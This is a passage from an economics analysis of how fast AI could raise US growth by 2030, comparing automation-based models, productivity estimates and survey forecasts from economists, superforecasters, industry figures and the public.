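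Collaborative AI would therefore probably raise output while leaving growth dependent on human time. The growth forgone would be small unless fully autonomous AI works as well as its supporters expect. Research on white-box agents could also help autonomy, since work that is easier to follow should take less effort to check. But in experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw the evidence behind an agent's answers did not catch more errors.

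### Why growth could still be faster

The strongest reason to expect growth above 4 or 5 percent is that an economy can grow very fast without full automation. Epoch AI found that growth in its model could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent required automating roughly 50 to 70 percent. Tasks in the model are nonetheless hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI also does 30 percent of people's work when growth reaches 15 percent. Two quite different models therefore reach double-digit growth at a similar level of automation, long before the last human tasks become the main constraint.

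The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. The paper estimates that AI did only about 1.4 percent of people's work in mid-2026. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, it would have to do about 21 times as much within three and a half years. That would be extraordinarily fast for any earlier technology, but the starting estimate is cautious because it rests partly on data from late 2025 and counts assistive use at half weight.

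The assumed savings are cautious too. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude suggested a gain of 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, which means doing a task about five times as fast. The middle scenario assumes 0.45 for 2030. With 1.6 instead, total factor productivity would rise by about 8 percent rather than 3. The larger gain is probably too high for work as a whole, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at and may have to check its answers. But the gap is wide enough that the middle scenario could still be too low.

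Forecasters have also underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters who made that mistake should be less confident about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Their growth forecasts may not be as far off, because growth also depends on how fast firms adopt AI and build what it needs.

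### What forecasters expect

Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030 and, separately, how fast the economy would grow in each case. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

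*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and forecasters. All the groups expected slow AI progress to have essentially no effect on growth, and moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. They expected rapid progress to accelerate growth substantially, but only people from the AI industry thought growth would exceed 4 percent a year. Chivers says the fastest scenarios would bring growth not seen since the Second World War. That makes sense only for growth sustained over several years, because the US economy grew by 4.7 percent in 1999.

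Most of these forecasters therefore doubt explosive growth even when told to assume rapid progress in AI. Their disagreement with the AI industry is mainly about economics, so better AI test results alone will not settle it. The newsletter suggests that industry experts may be exaggerating to promote their own business. That is possible, but these experts may also have seen more of what AI can do. Economists may rely too much on the steady growth of the past century, when no machine could do most cognitive work by itself.

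Official and bank forecasts are lower still. *AI's phony war?*, an economics newsletter, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve expect growth below 2 percent over the next decade, and that Goldman Sachs expects slightly above 2 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The public appears to expect more growth than official forecasters do. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save and how much of the work it would do alone. They then ran the 3,259 complete sets of answers through their model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. Respondents did not forecast growth directly, so these figures combine the public's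 view of AI with the economists' view of how an economy responds to it.

| Source | Expected US growth per year |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | Below 2% over the next decade |
| Goldman Sachs | Slightly above 2% |
| Most groups in Karger's survey, if AI progress is rapid | No more than 4% |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% as a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
| US adults' answers, run through the model | 5.3% in 2030 |
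| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 15% is possible |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more is possible within the decade |

These forecasts cover different periods and make different assumptions about AI, so their range overstates how much forecasters disagree. Autonomy alone doesn't explain any of the differences between them. Someone who expects fully autonomous agents by 2030 can still expect growth of 4 percent if firms adopt the agents slowly, can't build data centres fast enough, or have many customers who prefer to deal with a person.
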